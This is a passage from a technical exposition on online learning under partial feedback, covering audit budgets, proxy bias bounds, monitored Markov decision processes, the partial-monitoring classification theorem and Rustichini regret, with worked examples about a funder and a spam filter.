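| Audits | Bound for random audits | No learner can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.014 |
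| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.0044 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.0014 |

An example with 100 audits shows how the last column is calculated. State 1 occurs with probability either 0.525 or 0.475, so it should appear in about 52.5 or 47.5 of the audits, but chance typically shifts the count by 5. The audits therefore point to the wrong programme about 31 per cent of the time. Choosing it loses 0.05 per round, so the expected regret is about 0.015.

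A learner with a fixed number of audits cannot get below this floor, so consistency requires the audits to continue forever. They can become extremely sparse, though. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that it is enough for the number of audits to grow like (ln n)(ln ln n)². Up to a constant factor, that is 26 audits in a thousand rounds, 95 in a million and 190 in a billion. The condition in the book is slightly weaker, requiring only that the number grow faster than (ln n)(ln ln n).

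So few audits are enough because the learner can restart in blocks of doubling length, as before. A million rounds fill about 20 blocks. The regret per round in a block depends on the number of audits in it, not the block's length, so that number needs to grow only slowly from block to block. It must grow faster than the logarithm of the block's position in the sequence, so that unlucky audits mislead the learner in only finitely many blocks.

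These counts apply in the limit, but a real funder has a finite horizon. If it spreads 95 audits over a fixed million rounds, its bound is 0.12. Lowering the bound to 0.01 takes about 13,900 audits. The table also shows expected regret, which a single run can exceed. With 10,000 audits, the bound on expected regret is 0.012, but the bound that holds with 95 per cent probability is 0.15.

The funder doesn't have to redraw its choice every round. A "lazy" version of the method keeps the same action until the next audit and has the same expected bound if the environment does not react to the learner's choices.

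This method fails without audits. As ε shrinks, the entries become rarer and larger, and at ε = 0 the formula would divide by zero. No other formula can give an estimate whose average equals the true loss, because without observations the estimate has the same distribution whether that loss is 0 or 1. Every running total stays at zero, so the learner keeps choosing each programme with probability one half.

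### The cost of treating a proxy as the outcome

A learner without audits may still have a proxy and may put it into the formula as if it were the payoff. Suppose outcomes come from a fixed random process and the proxy misstates each action's average payoff by at most b. The cost is easy to bound:

- The best action's true average is at most its proxy average plus b.
- The learner's own true average is a mixture of the averages of the actions it took, so it is at least the learner's proxy average minus b.
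- True regret is the first quantity minus the second, so per round it is at most the regret measured in the proxy plus 2b.

More rounds reduce the regret measured in the proxy, but they do nothing to the 2b.

Suppose the proxy averages are 0.55 for A and 0.50 for B, while the true averages are 0.45 and 0.60, so b is 0.10. The learner settles on A, and its proxy regret goes to zero. Learning from the proxy doubles its true regret, from 0.075 per round at the start, when it chose each programme half the time, to 0.15, which is within the limit of 0.20.

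The same reasoning shows when a proxy is good enough. If A leads B by g on the proxy, B can be truly better by at most 2b − g, so A is at least as good as B whenever g is at least 2b. In the earlier example, 62 of 100 readings favoured A, a lead of 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. If the true share of rounds favouring A was 0.70, then b = 0.08 and 2b = 0.16, so a funder who knew b could safely choose A. If the true share was 0.40, then b = 0.22, and B could be better by as much as 0.44 − 0.24 = 0.20, which is how much better it actually was.

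The assumption of a fixed random process matters here because, when payoffs change over time, the proxy must also be accurate to within b on the rounds in which the learner chose each action. Suppose A succeeds in every odd round but the proxy credits it in every even round, while B never succeeds and the proxy never credits it. The proxy has both averages exactly right, so b = 0. But a learner that chooses A only in even rounds never succeeds, even though it scores 0.5 per round on the proxy, as much as if it always chose A.

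The learner cannot determine b from the proxy alone. Proxy averages of 0.55 and 0.50 are consistent with true averages of 0.55 and 0.50, in which case b is zero, but they are equally consistent with true averages of 0.45 and 0.60. Estimating b requires other information, such as knowledge of how the proxy works or cases in which someone observed both the proxy and the outcome.

Audits can provide such cases. In the example, about 87 random audits would be enough to estimate the difference between the programmes with a standard error of 0.075, half the true gap of 0.15. (This assumes that each audit reveals how both programmes would have done, and that they succeed independently of each other.)

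A learner with audits can also keep using the proxy. Mitra and Gopalan (2019), in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, start with a guess g for each loss and correct it only after an audit. The entry is g + (ℓ − g)/ε in audited rounds and g in all others, so its average is again ℓ. Their guess is an estimate of the action's average past loss, but the calculation works for any guess that doesn't depend on the coin, including a proxy reading.

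Audits remove the proxy's bias, and a good proxy keeps the corrections small, which removes most of the noise that the audits introduce. Suppose an action fails in 40 per cent of rounds and the proxy is wrong about it in 5 per cent. The average squared correction is then 0.05, compared with 0.40 if the learner always guesses zero. If audits are rare, the learner needs only about an eighth as many to estimate that action's average equally well.

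Mitra and Gopalan aimed to reduce regret when losses are steady. With √T audits in T rounds, the standard method has total regret of order T^(3/4), while theirs achieves roughly √T if the best action's losses vary little enough. But the constants in their bound are large. For two actions and a million rounds, the bound exceeds a million, so the improvement applies to much longer horizons.

### Rewards behind a monitor

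*Monitored Markov decision processes* describe situations in which a learner's actions can affect what it observes. A Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an agent moves between states and receives a reward that depends on its state and action. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward. The agent receives the reward either way, and it may be able to influence the monitor, for example by carrying a measuring device or asking a supervisor.

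*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a corridor to show how ordinary exploration can fail. The corridor has a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end, and the agent starts near the left. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to fetch the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent can't learn this without pushing it at some point.

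Many learning algorithms are optimistic: they assume untried options are excellent until experience shows otherwise. In the corridor, an optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable, so it walks to the left one, which is closer. It does not observe the reward there, so it has no reason to change its estimate, and it repeats this forever. It never pushes the button because, by all its estimates, doing so would only reduce its reward.

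Parisi and colleagues replace optimism with a counting rule. At time t, the agent finds the state-action pair it has tried least often and divides ln t by that pair's count. If the ratio is above a threshold, the agent goes and tries that pair. Otherwise, it takes the action that currently looks best. With a threshold of 1, it will have tried every pair about 14 times by step one million and 21 times by step one billion. As with audits, checking grows only logarithmically.

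They prove that the agent's behaviour converges to an optimal policy under three assumptions. The agent can get from any situation to any other, which rules out traps. Every reward is visible in some situation the agent can reach. The monitor is truthful, meaning it shows either the true reward or nothing.

A problem that meets the second condition is *solvable*. It is *unsolvable* if even one reward can never be seen, and if no reward can ever be seen, it is the hopeless case from the first section. For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues aim for a cautious policy. They consider every problem that the agent could not distinguish from its own, assume that each reward it can never see has the lowest possible value, and choose the best policy under that assumption. Suppose that in their example the snake is worth −1, the gold 0.5 and the treasure 1. The cautious agent takes the gold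 and gets 0.5 for certain. If the hidden option was the treasure, the agent gets 0.5 less than it could have each time and never finds out.

A cautious agent, which assumes the worst about unseen rewards, may never look for those it could see with some effort. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm therefore combines two routines. One assumes the worst about rewards the agent has never seen and adds a bonus to its estimates of the others. The bonus for each reward shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has seen it. The other routine sends the agent to look for unseen rewards. They prove that the number of steps on which the agent falls noticeably short of the cautious policy has a polynomial bound, whether or not the problem is solvable.

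Parisi and colleagues tested their method on small environments, some with hidden rewards and some without, and it outperformed existing methods. Kazemipour and colleagues then compared their own algorithm with Parisi's on more than four dozen benchmarks, including all the earlier environments. The newer algorithm learned faster, and its advantage was larger when the agent knew in advance how the monitor worked. On unsolvable problems, it converged to the cautious policy.

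These results do not cover a proxy that is wrong. Kazemipour and colleagues assume a truthful monitor to exclude cases such as a monitor that always displays zero. If a supervisor's ratings are biased, the agent will treat them as true rewards and can lose as much as the 2b bound allows, or more in problems where one error affects many later steps. The agent also cannot infer an unseen reward from the ones it has seen without further assumptions about how the seen and unseen rewards are related.

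### How many audits to buy

A funder with a proxy should therefore find out whether it can buy even a few random audits of the target outcome. If an audit costs as much as c successes, the cost of m audits plus the remaining regret is at most cm + n√(2 ln N / m). For two programmes, this bound is smallest at about m = 0.7 × (n/c)^(2/3).

With c = 5 and 10,000 rounds, the funder should buy about 111 audits, and the total cost is at most 0.17 per round. With a million rounds, it should buy about 2,400, and the bound falls to 0.036 per round. With only 100 rounds, the formula gives 5 audits and a cost of up to 0.78 per round, so by this bound the funder would do better to toss a coin. Mitra and Gopalan report that the total cost grows at the same rate, n^(2/3), in problems where every observation has a price.

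The timing of an audit can also matter. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024) consider a platform that must decide which posts to flag as harmful but can send only k of T posts to human review. The reviewer identifies the right decision before the platform acts, so the review improves that decision as well as later ones. Up to about T^(2/3) reviews, or 10,000 for a million posts, total regret is of the usual order T/√k. Beyond that, it falls to the order of T²/k². With about 31,600 reviews, regret is roughly 1,000 instead of 5,600, ignoring constants.

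An audit can show whether a proxy tracks the target outcome only if the audit observes that outcome. A funder that has a second analyst check its indicator readings can correct mistakes in the readings, but it does not learn whether the indicator tracks success.

Auditors may also be able to reach only some rounds. Suppose they can reach 90 per cent of them, and A leads B by 0.2 in those rounds. The remaining tenth can shift the overall difference by at most 0.1 either way, so A is ahead by at least 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08. If auditors can reach only 70 per cent of the rounds, A could be ahead by as much as 0.44 or behind by as much as 0.16. Buying more audits of the reachable rounds would not narrow that range.

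## Testing whether the signals reveal the best action

A funder that can never audit the target outcome may still be able to learn from its signals. The theory of partial monitoring provides a test for this, which the funder can do on paper before the first round. The test needs two tables. The *loss matrix* gives the loss of each action (here, one minus its payoff) under each possible outcome. The *signal matrix* gives what the funder would observe for each action and outcome.

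*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) illustrates both tables with a simple spam filter. The filter can label an email as spam or genuine, or answer "don't know". The loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Answering "don't know" always incurs a loss of c, but it reveals whether the email is spam.

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if genuine | Signal if spam | Signal if genuine |
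|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label spam | 0 | 1 | nothing | nothing |
| Label genuine | 1 | 0 | nothing | nothing |
| "Don't know" | c | c | "it was spam" | "it was genuine" |

The filter knows the whole table in advance. After it labels an email, though, it never finds out whether the label was right.

### Regions and neighbours

Let s be the share of emails that are spam. Labelling everything as spam loses 1 − s per email on average, labelling everything as genuine loses s, and always answering "don't know" loses c. If c = 0.2, the best action is "genuine" when s is below 0.2, "don't know" when s is between 0.2 and 0.8, and "spam" when s is above 0.8.

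Each action therefore has a region of outcome frequencies where it is best. Two actions are *neighbours* if their regions both have some width and share a border, where the two actions tie for best. With two possible outcomes the border is a single point, and with three it is a line segment. At c = 0.2, "don't know" is a neighbour of both labels. The labels are not neighbours of each other, because they tie only at s = 0.5, where "don't know" is better than both.

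A learner only needs to compare neighbouring actions, because an action that is not the best always has a neighbour with a lower expected loss (Bartók, Zolghadr and Szepesvári, 2012, *An adaptive algorithm for finite stochastic partial monitoring*).

### Weighting the signals

For each pair of neighbours, we try to assign a number, or weight, to every signal of every action. Under each outcome, the weights on the signals that the actions would produce must add up to the difference between the two neighbours' losses.

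If such weights exist, the pair is *globally observable*. The pair is *locally observable* if weights on the signals of those two actions are enough. (Any other action that ties with them along the whole border may also contribute.)

With c = 0.2, labelling an email as spam loses 0.2 less than answering "don't know" if the email is spam and 0.8 more if it is genuine. The weights are therefore −0.2 on the signal "it was spam" and 0.8 on the signal "it was genuine". Both signals come from "don't know", which is one of the two actions in the pair, so the pair is locally observable.

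The learner can use these weights to estimate the difference in loss. If 90 per cent of the emails it has asked about were spam, the estimated difference is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.10, so labelling everything as spam would lose 0.10 less per email than asking every time. Asking about more emails makes the observed frequencies, and therefore the estimate, more accurate.

The weights only have to reproduce differences between losses. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that in some easy problems the learner cannot estimate the losses themselves. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making Algorithms, Regret Bounds and Applications* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) describes a learner that picks two options at a time. It collects the reward of both, but observes only a noisy measure of how much better one was than the other. The learner never finds out how good either option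 is, but it can still settle on the best one.

### Four kinds of problem

The classification theorem covers every problem with finitely many actions, outcomes and signals. The last column below gives the minimax regret, the lowest worst-case regret any learner can achieve over n rounds.

| Result of the test | Class | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| There are no neighbours | Trivial | 0 |
| Every pair is locally observable | Easy | order √n |
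| Every pair is globally observable, but not every pair locally | Hard | order n^(2/3) |
| Some pair is not globally observable | Hopeless | proportional to n |

No finite problem has a rate in between. To reduce regret per round by a factor of ten, a learner needs about 100 times as many rounds in an easy problem and 1,000 times as many in a hard one, while no number of rounds is enough in a hopeless one.

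The spam filter can fall into any of the first three classes, depending on c:

- **c = 0.** "Don't know" is never worse than a label, so a filter that always gives this answer has no regret. Each label is best only at a single point, so there are no neighbours.
- **c above 0 and below 1/2.** "Don't know" is a neighbour of both labels, and its own signals are enough for both comparisons. The problem is easy.
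- **c = 1/2.** The two labels are now neighbours. "Don't know" is best only at s = 0.5, where it ties with both of them. That tie allows its signals to count in the local test, so the problem is still easy.
- **c above 1/2.** "Don't know" is never best. The labels are neighbours, and their losses differ by −1 if the email is spam and by 1 if it is genuine. Their own signals are the same in both cases, so no weights on them can produce two different sums. Weights of −1 and 1 on the signals from "don't know" do produce them, so the problem is hard.

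Without the "don't know" option, the filter can only choose between the two labels. This is Lattimore and Szepesvári's example of a hopeless problem, and it is the same as the funder's problem without an indicator.

### Why the cost of asking changes the rate

Suppose c = 0.6 and about half the emails are spam. The expected loss from a question is then about 0.1 higher than from a guess, and the filter has to ask some questions even though asking is never the best action. The funder faced the same trade-off when it bought audits, so the best number of questions and the resulting regret are again of order n^(2/3).

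With c = 0.2, the difficult cases are those where s is close to 0.2 or 0.8, because "don't know" is then nearly the best action. Suppose it is worse than labelling by a small gap g. The filter needs about 1/g² questions to detect the gap, and each adds g to the loss, so the total is about 1/g. The loss also cannot exceed gn, even if the filter asks in every round. The smaller of 1/g and gn is never more than √n. Bartók and colleagues use this argument to explain the rate in easy problems. Over a million emails, √n is 1,000 and n^(2/3) is 10,000.

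### Prices and rankings

In an example from Kirschner and colleagues, a seller offers a product for $1, $2 or $3, and the most each customer will pay is also one of these amounts. If the customer buys, the seller's loss is the difference between that maximum and the price. If the customer doesn't buy, the loss is $2. The seller sees only whether the customer buys.

Suppose half the customers have a limit of $1 and half have a limit of $3. Charging $1 or $3 then loses 1 on average, and charging $2 loses 1.5. So $1 and $3 are neighbours, because they tie here and $2 is worse. The loss from charging $1 minus the loss from charging $3 is −2, −1 or 2 for customers with limits of $1, $2 and $3. Everyone buys at $1, and customers with limits of $1 and $2 both refuse to pay $3, so the seller can't tell −2 from −1 without sometimes charging $2.

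With that price available, weights exist: −1 for a refusal at $3, 2 for a sale at $3, and −1 for a refusal at $2. The problem is therefore hard. Bartók and colleagues' algorithm can still achieve a rate of √n here if the mix of customers stays away from the difficult border, even if this isn't known in advance.

The classification also depends on what the learner wants. Zhang and Tewari (2023), in *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback*, studied a program that repeatedly ranks m items, each either relevant or not, and then sees the relevance of only the top k. They compared several ways of scoring the ranking:

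- One score is the number of relevant items in the top n places. The problem is easy even when k = 1. Order within the top n doesn't affect the score, so the program can put any of its choices first and check it for free.
- Another score counts the pairs in which an irrelevant item is ranked above a relevant one. The problem is hard unless k is at least m − 1. If the program is unsure about the order of the last two of ten items and sees only the top item, it has to move one of them to the top to learn about it, and this can make the ranking worse.
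- For three other scores, which are normalised versions of common ranking measures, Zhang and Tewari cite an earlier proof that regret is linear in the number of rounds when k = 1.

With ten items and k = 1, the problem can therefore be easy, hard or hopeless with the same signals, depending on the score. If an organisation changes its target outcome, it needs to test again whether its data are sufficient.

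### Learning by elimination

Bartók and colleagues describe an algorithm called Balaton for easy problems in which the outcomes come from a fixed random process. It works as follows:

1. Take each remaining action in turn and record how often each of its signals appears.
2. For each pair of neighbours, multiply the observed frequencies by the weights to estimate the difference in losses.
3. When an estimated difference is larger than its margin of error, eliminate the worse action and everything that lies beyond it.
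4. Repeat with the actions that remain.

Suppose c = 0.2 and 90 per cent of emails are spam. Labelling everything as genuine loses 0.7 more than "don't know", so the filter drops that label after a few questions. "Don't know" loses only 0.1 more than labelling everything as spam. This gap is a seventh as large, so the filter needs about 49 times as many questions to detect it. It then labels every email as spam and stops asking.

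This method can fail in hard problems. If c = 0.6 and exactly half the emails are spam, the filter never eliminates either label and keeps incurring loss by asking questions forever. Bartók and colleagues' own algorithm, CBP, therefore limits how often the learner may take an action purely for information. The limit rises more slowly than the number of rounds. CBP achieves the best possible rate in both easy and hard problems, up to logarithmic factors.

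Elimination can fail when an adversary chooses the outcomes, because an action that was worse early on may later become the best. Lattimore and Szepesvári's algorithm instead applies exponential weights to the estimated differences between each action and its neighbours, then combines these local choices into a single set of probabilities. In *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019), exponential weights only propose the probabilities, and the algorithm then solves an optimisation problem in every round to choose the probabilities it will use and the weights on the signals. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) extends this line of work to learners that see some information about each round before they act.

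### Who proved the theorem

In 2001, Piccolboni and Schindelhauer proved that a problem is hopeless if it is not globally observable, and that otherwise a learner can achieve regret of order n^(3/4). Rustichini had studied such problems in 1999 with a weaker benchmark. In 2006, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz improved the n^(3/4) bound to n^(2/3) and found a problem in which no learner can do better.

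In 2010, Bartók and others identified the four classes for almost all problems with two outcomes. A year later they introduced local observability and extended the result to any finite number of outcomes, when the outcomes come from a fixed random process. Foster and Rakhlin then obtained the √n rate when an adversary chooses the outcomes.

The adversarial case remained unresolved for games with actions that are never the only best one but may provide information, such as "don't know" at c = 1/2. Lattimore and Szepesvári resolved these games and corrected errors in earlier proofs. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019), they also removed a leftover logarithmic factor from the √n rate.

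They also stress that the theorem concerns only how regret grows with n. The constant in front of the rate depends on the problem and can be very large, so an "easy" problem may still take an impractical number of rounds. With infinitely many outcomes, the four classes no longer cover every problem. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* reports Lattimore's result that for every exponent between 1/2 and 1, some problem has minimax regret of roughly n to that power.

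### Signals with known noise

The funder's indicator doesn't fit into the two tables, because it can give either reading in either state. The funder could treat each combination of state and reading as a separate outcome, which gives four outcomes. A's payoff minus B's is 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2. "Favours A" can occur in both states, so its weight would have to be both 1 and −1. If the four outcomes can occur in any proportions, the problem is hopeless.

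The funder can do better if it knows how often the indicator is wrong. Kirschner and colleagues' linear version of the theory uses this knowledge. It describes the world with a fixed list of unknown numbers, which for the funder are q and 1 − q, the shares of rounds in each state. Each action's expected payoff is a weighted sum of these numbers, and so is each average signal, to which the model adds noise. The learner knows both sets of weights and may also know limits on the unknown numbers. Kirschner and colleagues proved that the same four classes apply whenever the number of actions is finite.

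Those limits alone can determine a problem's class. In one of their examples, the signals carry no information, the first action's reward is the sum of two unknown numbers, and the second action's reward is always zero. The problem is trivial if the unknown numbers are probabilities, because the first action is then always best. If they can also be negative, either action could be best and the signals can't show which, so the problem is hopeless.

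The same authors show that a single algorithm, information-directed sampling, is nearly optimal in all four classes. In each round, it chooses the probabilities of its actions to minimise the ratio of squared expected regret to expected information gain. Suppose c = 0.6 and the spam filter has narrowed the share of emails that are spam to between 49 and 51 per cent. It then answers "don't know" about 22 per cent of the time, falling to about 2 per cent when the range is 49.9 to 50.1 per cent. An optimistic learner would never answer "don't know", because that cannot be the best action when c = 0.6.

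For the funder, suppose the indicator is right 80 per cent of the time in both states. The weights x on "favours A" and y on "favours B" must average 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2:

0.8x + 0.2y = 1 and 0.2x + 0.8y = −1.

The solution is x = 5/3 and y = −5/3. Both programmes produce the same readings, so the pair is locally observable and the problem is easy. If 56 per cent of readings favour A, the estimated payoff difference is 0.56 × 5/3 − 0.44 × 5/3 = 0.20. A therefore succeeds in 60 per cent of rounds and B in 40 per cent.

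The funder can also enter these weights into the exponential-weights rule in place of the true payoff differences. This works even if the states follow no fixed random process, as long as the errors are independent from round to round. The regret bound from before is then multiplied by the size of the largest weight. For an indicator that is right with the same probability r in both states, the weights are ±1/(2r − 1):

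| Indicator is right | Weights | Rounds until the bound falls to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ±1 | 3,500 |
| 80% | ±1.67 | 9,600 |
| 60% | ±5 | 87,000 |
| 55% | ±10 | 350,000 |
| 51% | ±50 | 8.7 million |
| 50% | none exist | never |

If a funder knows that an indicator is right only 20 per cent of the time, the indicator is as useful as one that is right 80 per cent of the time, because the funder can reverse its readings.

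*Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds* confirms, for a similar case, that weak signals unavoidably increase regret. The learner observes ε times its own action's loss plus (1 − ε) times the average loss of all actions. If there are two actions with losses of 0 and 1, and ε is 0.1, it observes 0.45 for the better action and 0.55 for the worse one. The problem is always easy, but the regret bound grows in proportion to 1/ε, and no learner can do much better.

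The paper also covers signals that pool several results. Suppose a funder has three programmes. Backing the first shows the average loss of programmes 1 and 2, backing the second shows the average of all three, and backing the third shows the average of 2 and 3. Call these averages x, y and z. Programme 1's loss is then 3y − 2z, programme 3's is 3y − 2x, and either one can be used to find programme 2's. The funder can therefore recover every loss, but to compare programmes 1 and 2 it also has to back programme 3, so the problem is hard. If there were only two programmes and backing either one showed their average loss, the problem would be hopeless.

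### When the link is unknown

Now suppose that the indicator favours A in 90 per cent of state-1 rounds and in 50 per cent of state-2 rounds. The weights must satisfy 0.9x + 0.1y = 1 and 0.5x + 0.5y = −1, which gives x = 1.5 and y = −3.5. The same 56 per cent of readings for A leads to the opposite conclusion:

| | Right 80% of the time in both states | Favours A in 90% of state-1 and 50% of state-2 rounds |
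|---|---|---|
| Weight on "favours A" | 5/3 | 1.5 |
| Weight on "favours B" | −5/3 | −3.5 |
| Estimated payoff of A minus B | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| Share of state-1 rounds, q | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Best programme | A | B |

Both values of q reproduce the readings exactly, since 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.2 and 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.5 both equal 0.56. With either pair of rates, the problem is easy and the funder has a √n guarantee. But a funder that uses the first set of weights when the second is correct will settle on A and keep losing 0.70 per round.

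The funder doesn't need to know both rates exactly. If the indicator favours A more often in state 1 than in state 2, A is the better programme exactly when the share of readings for A exceeds the average of the two rates. That average is 0.50 in the first case and 0.70 in the second, and the observed share, 0.56, lies between them. A funder that could show the average was below 0.56 would know to back A without knowing either rate.

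The learner therefore does not have to observe the target outcome, but does have to know how the signals depend on it. The funder cannot get that knowledge from the indicator's readings and needs another source, such as audits or further indicators.

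## Choosing when the signals leave the best action open

A funder that cannot find out how its indicator depends on success still has to back a programme. Its problem is hopeless by the ordinary standard. In *Minimizing Regret* (1999), Rustichini proposed an easier standard that every learner can meet.

### The best promise the signals allow

The ordinary benchmark is the payoff of the best action, given the outcomes that occurred. Rustichini's benchmark is the highest payoff that a learner could have guaranteed if it had known only the signals. The definition has three steps:

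1. A *mixture* p gives each action a probability, and q gives the share of rounds in which each outcome occurs. Write r(p, q) for the average payoff of the mixture p when outcomes occur in the shares q.
2. Let s be the signal frequencies, meaning how often each action would produce each signal. Several different q may produce the same s. Let ρ(p, s) be the lowest r(p, q) among them.
3. The benchmark is the highest ρ(p, s) that any mixture can achieve.

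Rustichini regret is this benchmark minus the learner's average payoff. Rustichini proved that in every finite problem, some strategy brings this regret to zero or below in the long run, with probability 1. Lugosi and colleagues point out that even a learner that knew s in advance could not guarantee more than the benchmark, because the true q might be the worst one consistent with s.

No problem is hopeless under this standard. The benchmark and the best mixture depend on the outcomes only through s, so they are the same for any two situations with the same signals, even if their best actions differ. The learner can estimate s by trying every action often enough, and then play the best mixture for that estimate.

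### Matching pennies in the dark

Without an indicator, q could be anything from 0 to 1. A funder that backs A with probability p is then guaranteed only the smaller of p and 1 − p. This guarantee is highest at p = 1/2, so the benchmark is 1/2. *Internal Regret with Partial Monitoring* (Perchet, 2011) scores a match as 1 and a mismatch as −1, so its benchmark is 0, but the best mixture is still p = 1/2.

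Always choosing A or always choosing B guarantees nothing. Only choosing between them by coin toss guarantees a half on average. When a learner sees every outcome, however, some single action is always as good as any random mixture of actions.

A funder that chooses by coin toss has an expected Rustichini regret of zero from the first round. If every round is in state 1, it succeeds half as often as a funder that always backs A.

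### When partial signals raise the guarantee

Lugosi and colleagues give an example with two actions and three outcomes. The risky action pays 1 under outcome 1 and nothing otherwise, while the safe action always pays 1/2. Outcome 1 always produces signal a, and outcome 3 always produces signal b. Outcome 2 produces b with a small probability ε and a otherwise. With ε = 0.2, the figures are:

| Share of signal a | Possible share of outcome 1 | Benchmark | Best action |
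|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 to 0.80 | 0.50 | safe |
| 0.85 | 0.25 to 0.85 | 0.50 | safe |
| 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.50 | either |
| 0.95 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.75 | risky |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | risky |

The share of outcome 1 is lowest when outcome 3 never occurs. If that share is x, signal a appears in a share x + 0.8(1 − x) of the rounds. Setting this equal to 0.95 gives x = 0.75. The benchmark exceeds 1/2 only when a appears in more than 90 per cent of the rounds, or, in general, in more than a share 1 − ε/2 of them.

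When ε is very small, the benchmark is sensitive to tiny differences in the signals. With ε = 0.01, the benchmark rises from 0.5 to 1 as the share of a goes from 0.995 to 1, so it takes many rounds to determine which guarantee the learner has.

The funder's problem has a similar shape if it knows its indicator's error rates roughly. Suppose the indicator favours A in 80 to 90 per cent of state-1 rounds and in 20 to 50 per cent of state-2 rounds. Call the true rates a and b, and let f be the share of all readings that favour A. Then

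q = (f − b) / (a − b).

For f = 0.56, this is highest at a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, where q = 0.60, and lowest at a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, where q = 0.15. These are the two cases from the end of the last section, and every value in between is possible too. (To fit the formal definition, split each state into two versions, one for each extreme error rate. This gives four outcomes whose signal frequencies the funder knows.)

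When f is between 0.50 and 0.70, q could be above or below 1/2, and the benchmark is 0.5. Outside that interval, the funder can guarantee more. At f = 0.44, q is at most 0.40, so backing B guarantees 0.60. At f = 0.78, q is at least 0.70, so backing A guarantees 0.70.

### A method for reaching the benchmark

Rustichini's proof does not supply a usable method. Lugosi and colleagues found one that extends the exponential-weights rule. When the signals don't depend on the learner's action, it works as follows:

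1. Keep the same mixture for a block of rounds and record how often each signal appears.
2. Among all outcome frequencies that fit this record, find those that are worst for the mixture just used.
3. Credit every action with the payoff it would have earned under those frequencies.
4. Update the probabilities by exponential weights and start the next block.

Suppose 56 per cent of the readings in a block favour A. If the funder backed A more than half the time, the worst case is q = 0.15, so the funder credits A with 0.15 and B with 0.85. If it backed A less than half the time, the worst case is q = 0.60, so the funder credits A with 0.60 and B with 0.40. Either way, the update moves the funder back toward an even split.

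The method also works when the outcomes follow no fixed random process, because the average guarantee across separate blocks is at least as high as the guarantee for the whole run. Suppose 42 per cent of readings favour A in the first half and 78 per cent in the second. The funder can secure 0.63 in the first half by backing B and 0.70 in the second by backing A, for an average of 0.67. Over the whole run, 60 per cent of readings favour A, and the benchmark for that share is only 0.5.

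Perchet's method instead predicts the signal frequencies and plays the best mixture for that prediction. Earlier methods of this kind used an arbitrary fine grid of predictions, which made them slow and left a small error. Perchet builds the grid around the regions in which one mixture stays best. The funder's problem has only three such regions: the funder backs B when f is below 0.50, tosses a coin when f is between 0.50 and 0.70, and backs A when f is above 0.70.

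This method also meets a stricter standard, called *internal regret*. Given only the signals from the rounds in which the funder tossed a coin, no other mixture would have guaranteed a noticeably better result in those rounds.

### How fast the learner gets there

Three papers brought the speed of learning close to the best possible. In the last of them, *Online Learning and Blackwell Approachability with Partial Monitoring* (2017), Kwon and Perchet proved their rates for a wider family of problems that includes this one. The last column omits constants and logarithms.

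| Result | Signals | Regret per round | Rounds to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugosi and colleagues | fixed by the outcome alone | n^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Lugosi and colleagues | random, depending on the outcome alone | n^(−1/4) | 100 million |
| Lugosi and colleagues | random, depending on outcome and action | n^(−1/5) | 10 billion |
| Perchet | random, depending on outcome and action | n^(−1/3) | 1 million |
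| Kwon and Perchet | random, depending on the outcome alone | n^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

The funder's readings are random but don't depend on which programme it backs, so the last row applies. When signals do depend on the action, the learner has to keep trying actions that may be poor, and no method can beat a rate of n^(−1/3) in every such problem.

Some problems have a rate between these two. Total regret is n times regret per round, so rates of n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/3) give totals of √n and n^(2/3). Researchers had speculated that these two totals and zero were the only ones possible under Rustichini's standard, matching the ordinary classification without its hopeless class. Lattimore disproved this in 2022 with a game of nine actions and eight outcomes whose lowest achievable total regret is about n^(4/7).

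In this game, two unknown quantities, u and v, determine which actions are good, and the learner can play optimally once it knows the sign of either one. With 10 million rounds, and again ignoring constants, it can proceed in three stages:

1. It spends 10,000 rounds trying all the actions, two of which are always expensive. This costs about 10,000 and measures u and v to within 0.01. If either is clearly larger than that in size, the learner knows its sign and can stop exploring.
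2. Otherwise both are smaller than about 0.01. Three of the actions reveal u, and their cost per round is proportional to the sizes of u and v, so they are now cheap. A million rounds of them cost about 10,000 and measure u to within 0.001.
3. If the sign of u is still unclear, u is at most about 0.001 in size. The learner guesses the sign, and a wrong guess costs about 0.001 in each remaining round, or about 10,000 in total.

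The total is on the order of n^(4/7), or 10,000, compared with about 3,200 for √n and 46,000 for n^(2/3). The same game is hopeless by the ordinary standard. Lattimore conjectures that the possible exponents are 0, 1/2 and the sequence 2/3, 4/7, 8/15, 16/31 and so on, which approaches 1/2.

### Two rules for the same range

Rustichini's benchmark is a *maximin* rule, which chooses the mixture whose worst possible payoff is highest. The cautious agent in monitored decision processes follows the same rule when it assumes the worst about rewards it can never see. *Minimax regret* instead chooses the mixture whose largest possible shortfall from the best action is smallest. The two rules choose different mixtures when q could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.60.

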